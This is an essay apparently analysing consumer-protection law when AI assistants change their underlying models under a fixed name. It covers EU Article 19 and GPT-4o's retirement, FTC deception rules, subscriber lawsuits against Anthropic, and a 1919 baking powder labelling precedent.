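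Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, governs changes to digital services that a company supplies over time. It does not protect business customers, only consumers. Farinha (2021), in *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader*, explains that the directive also covers consumers who pay nothing, if the company uses their personal data for more than supplying the service or obeying the law. People on ChatGPT's free plan may therefore have the same rights as subscribers.

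Companies must make some changes, such as security updates, to keep a service in line with the contract. Under Article 19, a company may go further if it meets these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer of the change clearly and comprehensibly.
- If the change harms her access to the service or her use of it, and the harm is more than minor, the company also tells her reasonably in advance what will change and when, and that she may end the contract. It must do so in a form she can keep, such as an email.

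After a harmful change, the consumer has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, counted from the day she receives notice of the change or the day it happens, whichever is later. She does not have this right if the company lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the contract's requirements.

### GPT-4o's retirement under Article 19

Suppose a woman in Lyon had a ChatGPT Plus subscription for private use and chose GPT-4o every day until OpenAI removed it in February 2026. She had a consumer contract for a continuing service, and her price did not go up. OpenAI gave low use as its reason for removing GPT-4o, so it could not easily claim that it had to do so to keep to the contract. Article 19 therefore applies if the removal was a "modification", a word that the directive does not define.

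Farinha argues that "modification" in Article 19 should be read broadly, to include any change to a service's characteristics. On this reading, Instagram modified its service when it stopped showing posts in order of date and began ranking them by machine learning, and Facebook modifies its service even when it rearranges its buttons. Replacing the model that writes ChatGPT's answers seems at least as large a change. OpenAI could reply that subscribers buy access to a changing selection of models, as Netflix subscribers buy access to a changing catalog, but Farinha counts changes to Netflix's catalog as modifications too. Farinha wrote before ChatGPT existed, and a court could read "modification" more narrowly. But a reading that excluded changes to the model would leave little of ChatGPT for Article 19 to cover.

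The change must also affect the particular consumer. On Farinha's account, if Spotify improves the sound only for paying subscribers, it has not modified the service of its free users. By the same reasoning, OpenAI did not modify the service of free ChatGPT users when it withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, because they had lost access to that model the previous August.

Whether OpenAI had a valid reason depends partly on the wording of its contract. Farinha thinks this condition is aimed at "blank check" clauses, which let a company change anything at any time without explaining why. The directive's preamble gives examples of acceptable reasons, including a new technical environment, a growing number of users and "other important operational reasons". The expense of running a rarely used model might be an operational reason, if the contract mentions reasons of that kind.

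It is harder to say whether losing GPT-4o harmed the subscriber's use of ChatGPT. According to the preamble, a court should judge this objectively, from the nature and purpose of the service and the quality and main features normal for services of the same type. Her grief would count for little, and OpenAI could point out that its newer models did the same jobs and that Surge AI's blind comparison found no clear preference for GPT-4o over GPT-5.

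She could answer that conversation is one of ChatGPT's main purposes, so the assistant's manner is part of its quality. OpenAI has presented changes of tone as improvements, so she could also argue that losing a warmer tone can make the product worse. She would still have to persuade the court that the harm was more than minor, even though OpenAI had added warmth settings that might restore some of what she missed.

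If she succeeded, OpenAI would have needed to give her proper notice. It announced the removal 15 days ahead, which may be reasonable for someone who only has to pick another model but is short for someone who has built her working day around the old one. The notice also had to reach her in a form she could keep and mention her right to end the contract, so a post on OpenAI's website would not have been enough. If OpenAI emailed her all this on 29 January, she could have ended the contract up to 15 March, but if it never told her, her 30 days to do so have arguably not begun.

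The right to end the contract adds little for someone who pays by the month and can cancel anyway. Someone who had paid for a year could recover the money for the remaining months, but neither subscriber would get GPT-4o back. A company can avoid such cancellations by keeping the old model available, as the Keep4o movement wanted, or it can decide that a few cancellations would cost less than keeping the model.

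### Changes that do little harm

Companies must clearly tell consumers even about harmless changes and improvements, so this duty matters most for people who trust a lasting name. If the woman with the medicines lived in the EU, the company would have to tell her about her new model even though it made fewer mistakes overall. It would probably not have to tell her in advance, because a court judging the harm objectively would look at the lower error rate and not at the particular answers she had stopped checking.

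OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 and listed the change in a changelog 25 days later. Article 19 allows a company to make such a change only if it informs consumers, which is difficult to reconcile with telling them weeks afterwards in a place where few of them look. OpenAI could argue that the article sets no date for telling consumers about changes that do little harm.

Farinha expects companies to find the conditions fairly easy to meet. A company might comply by writing "We have updated the model that answers you", which is clear and comprehensible. The woman with the medicines would then know something had changed, but she would have no particular reason to call her pharmacist.

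### The American test of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has used the same definition of deception since 1983. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. Individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute, so they rely on state laws, many of which use similar tests.

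Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* reproduces a ruling of 6 November 2026 that applied California's test to an AI subscription. Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith had sued Anthropic over its claim that the Max plans provide "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. Subscribers got that much more in each five-hour session, but their weekly limits were not five or 20 times higher. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the 20x plan gave only six times Pro's weekly usage.

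Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the advertising could mislead a significant portion of the public, or of the targeted customers, acting reasonably. Tse found it "plausibly misleading" because people who pay by the month could reasonably expect to get the extra usage by the month. Tse let the case continue but did not find that Anthropic had deceived anyone. Courts rarely dismiss such claims this early, because whether an advertisement deceives is usually a question of fact.

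A claim that the unchanged name ChatGPT deceives users would be much harder to win. The claimant would have to identify what OpenAI had represented to her. "20x more usage" can be checked against a measured amount, but the name "ChatGPT" at the top of a screen doesn't indicate which model is answering or how careful it is. She could argue that OpenAI misled her by not disclosing the change. She would then need evidence that a significant portion of users take the name to mean that the assistant's character has stayed the same, and researchers do not seem to have asked users about this. OpenAI would reply that reasonable people expect an app to change, especially when its maker publicizes new models as heavily as OpenAI does. She could more easily show that the change was material if, like the woman with the medicines, she had stopped checking answers because she trusted the earlier model.

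### Why a wrong label is a stronger case

A label that names the wrong model is a false statement of fact, so a claimant would not need to show what a name implies. Reasonable users believe such a label, and it is material to subscribers who pay partly for the choice of model.

In the September 2025 dispute, GPT-5 answered some messages from subscribers who had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI could point to the labels that some of them saw under those answers, and to its announcement earlier that month. The labels would be the better defense. In the Kahn case, Anthropic relied on a help page that explained the session limits, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, quotes Tse's reply that this disclosure was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages. OpenAI's announcement was in a blog post mostly about parental controls, which is at least as far from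 the model picker.

Unconfirmed reports from summer 2026 describe an even clearer case, in which the app labeled a mini model's answers "5.6 Sol used". If the reports are accurate, users had no correct label to read. OpenAI could not escape liability just by showing that a software fault caused the mislabeling, though the FTC would be less likely to act if the company had quickly corrected it.

The test would have been harder to apply to Claude Fable 5's hidden limit, because the label was correct even though Anthropic had weakened the model's answers. Anthropic had disclosed the limit in its system card, but few customers would have found it there. Most of the people affected were AI developers, who might not count as consumers. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under California's consumer statute because Kahn had not shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes.

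Even a successful claim may not lead to a better label. According to Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic* (2026), Tse also dismissed claims under two other California laws, partly because Kahn and Smith had remained subscribers after learning the truth. So they had not shown that they could ask the court to make Anthropic change its marketing. Users who keep their subscriptions after discovering a wrong label could face the same difficulty.

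### A baking powder that changed its ingredients

American courts have already considered cases in which a company changed a product but kept its name. A trademark identifies goods as coming from the same source and leads buyers to expect the same quality as last time. Its owner can usually change the product and keep the name, but the name can become deceptive if buyers have come to rely on what changed.

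For more than 60 years, makers of Dr. Price's Cream Baking Powder had used cream of tartar, an acid that comes from grapes. In September 1919 the Royal Baking Powder Company, which then owned the brand, began making the powder with phosphate, because cream of tartar by then cost more than five times as much. Rogers (1922), in *Royal Baking Powder Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, describes how Royal changed the packaging. On the first cans it printed "A Pure Phosphate Powder" in red across the back of the old label, but left the words "Pure Grape Cream of Tartar" there in more conspicuous black type. In August, before production began, it had already ordered 18 million permanent labels for later cans, with the old colors and layout. Flowers replaced the grapes in the picture, and "Standard for 60 years" became "Makers for 60 years". Royal also had the bottoms of the cans pushed up, because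 the new powder took up less room. Some of its advertisements announced that the price had fallen by nearly half but did not mention phosphate.

The FTC found that Royal had deceived the public, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld the FTC's order. Royal had argued that misrepresenting the ingredients of its own goods was not unfair competition. Rogers, the judge who wrote the opinion, relied on a recent Supreme Court decision against a company that labeled partly wool underwear as wool. That decision had established that false labels can be unlawful even if they are common in the trade and nobody means to mislead. Rogers wrote that Royal's case was new because the manufacturer was passing off one of its own products as another.

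A court that followed the Royal decision closely would probably not find the name ChatGPT deceptive by itself, although critics of the lasting assistant name could describe OpenAI in the same terms as Royal. Royal had spent decades telling buyers that cream of tartar was the only proper acid for baking powder and that phosphate was unwholesome, made from dissolved bones or from rocks formed by animal droppings. It was still publishing attacks on phosphate in May 1919. OpenAI has told people that newer models are better, not that GPT-4o is the only proper model for ChatGPT. Dr. Price's powder had also been a cream of tartar powder for six decades, while ChatGPT's default model changed several times in 2026 alone.

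Anthropic is a little closer to Royal's position because it has published a description of Claude's character. If it knowingly sold a model with different values under the name Claude and left the old description in place, it would be taking advantage of an expectation it had created. Anthropic is not known to have done this.

In *Royal Baking Powder Co. v. Emerson*, Stone considered the same powder under an Arkansas law on misbranded food. On the evidence in that case, the phosphate powder was as wholesome and effective as the old one, at about half the price. The label was still unlawful because a buyer who wanted cream of tartar got something else. By this reasoning, a company could not defend a deceptive name merely by proving that its new model was better.

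Stone thought the new label would have been almost unobjectionable if there had been no earlier one. It deceived regular customers, who recognized the can and no longer read the label, much as the woman with the medicines had stopped checking answers about combinations. Stone concluded that when a change would naturally affect buyers' attitude to a product, the maker must ensure that they are "effectively informed" of it. A changelog that regular users don't read would hardly meet that standard.

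The FTC let Royal keep selling phosphate powder as Dr. Price's if it dropped the word "Cream", added "phosphate" to the name and stopped using labels that resembled the old ones. This is close to the view that a company may keep an assistant's name if it discloses changes. OpenAI could do something similar by always showing the model's name next to "ChatGPT". But most people would not know what "GPT-6 Luna" meant, whereas shoppers in 1919 knew what phosphate was, partly from Royal's own advertisements.

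### The Pascual suit against Anthropic

Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reports that Claude subscriber Isabelo Pascual has sued Anthropic in federal court in northern California over a decline in the service itself. The proposed class action covers subscribers who bought directly from Anthropic between 4 March and 6 May 2026.

Pascual objects to a change on 26 March, after which subscribers used up their five-hour limits faster during busy weekday hours. The complaint also cites technical problems that Anthropic acknowledged between March and April. These problems weakened the reasoning of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and made it lose context and repeat tasks, which used up allowances sooner. Anthropic reset the limits, and on 6 May it raised them and ended the peak-hour rule. Pascual alleges that Anthropic kept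 charging full price throughout and refunded nobody. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*, describes what appears to be the same suit as "yet another" proposed class action over Claude's usage limits.

Anthropic had also deliberately lowered Claude's default effort to "medium" that spring. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told users that the company did this after feedback that Claude consumed too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. According to Fortune (2026), many users complained that Anthropic had not highlighted the change, and by late April some said they felt "gaslit" by its response to their complaints.

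In August 2026 Pascual's suit was still a proposed class action, so no judge had yet allowed Pascual to represent other subscribers. Anthropic does not appear to have answered it publicly, but its defense against Kahn and Smith may indicate what it will argue. Berg (2026), in *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, reports that Anthropic accused those subscribers of ignoring the terms of its promises.

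In that case, Tse rejected the claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period, because its terms allow it to change the limits and Max subscribers still got more weekly usage than Pro subscribers. Another judge could rule differently, but the same terms would make Pascual's complaint about the peak-hour rule harder to win. Tse let a claim for breach of contract proceed because the sales pages might be part of the contract. A claim for negligent misrepresentation also survived, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. This claim resembles the moral fault that Saul calls negligent misleading.

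Permission to change usage limits does not obviously include permission to supply weaker answers, so Pascual may do better with the complaint about quality. But a court would need to know how well Claude Code was supposed to reason. Anthropic had advertised a number for usage, and Kahn and Smith could compare what they received with that number. Pascual would need a comparable promise about quality, or evidence of what subscribers could reasonably expect.

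A European consumer would start from a better position. Under the Digital Content Directive, a service must match both the contract and consumers' reasonable expectations. If it doesn't, the consumer can ask the company to fix it for free within a reasonable time. If the company doesn't fix it, she may be entitled to a lower price or to end the contract. However, someone who used Claude Code for her job might not count as a consumer.

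### Laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds little for the user of an assistant whose model changes. It requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it does not require companies to say which model it is or that the model has changed.

The Act requires more information about general-purpose models, but most of it does not go to consumers. A developer has to keep technical documentation for regulators and tell companies that build its model into their own products what the model can and cannot do. A bank that runs a customer-service assistant on a GPT model is therefore entitled to information that a ChatGPT user is not. The developer also has to publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

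California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, comes closer to requiring developers to announce changes. A developer must publish a report on its website when it releases a new *frontier model* (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) or a substantially modified version of one. The report must cover basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as the risk of a model helping with biological weapons. Developers can include all this in a system card.

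Anyone can read such a report, but the company does not have to send it to users or compare the new version with the old one. It also does not have to report whether the model flatters users or makes mistakes about medicines. A retuning like GPT-6 Luna's in October 2026 might be too small to count as a substantial modification. A model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold is not covered, however many people use it. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a user who had relied on an outdated report could not.
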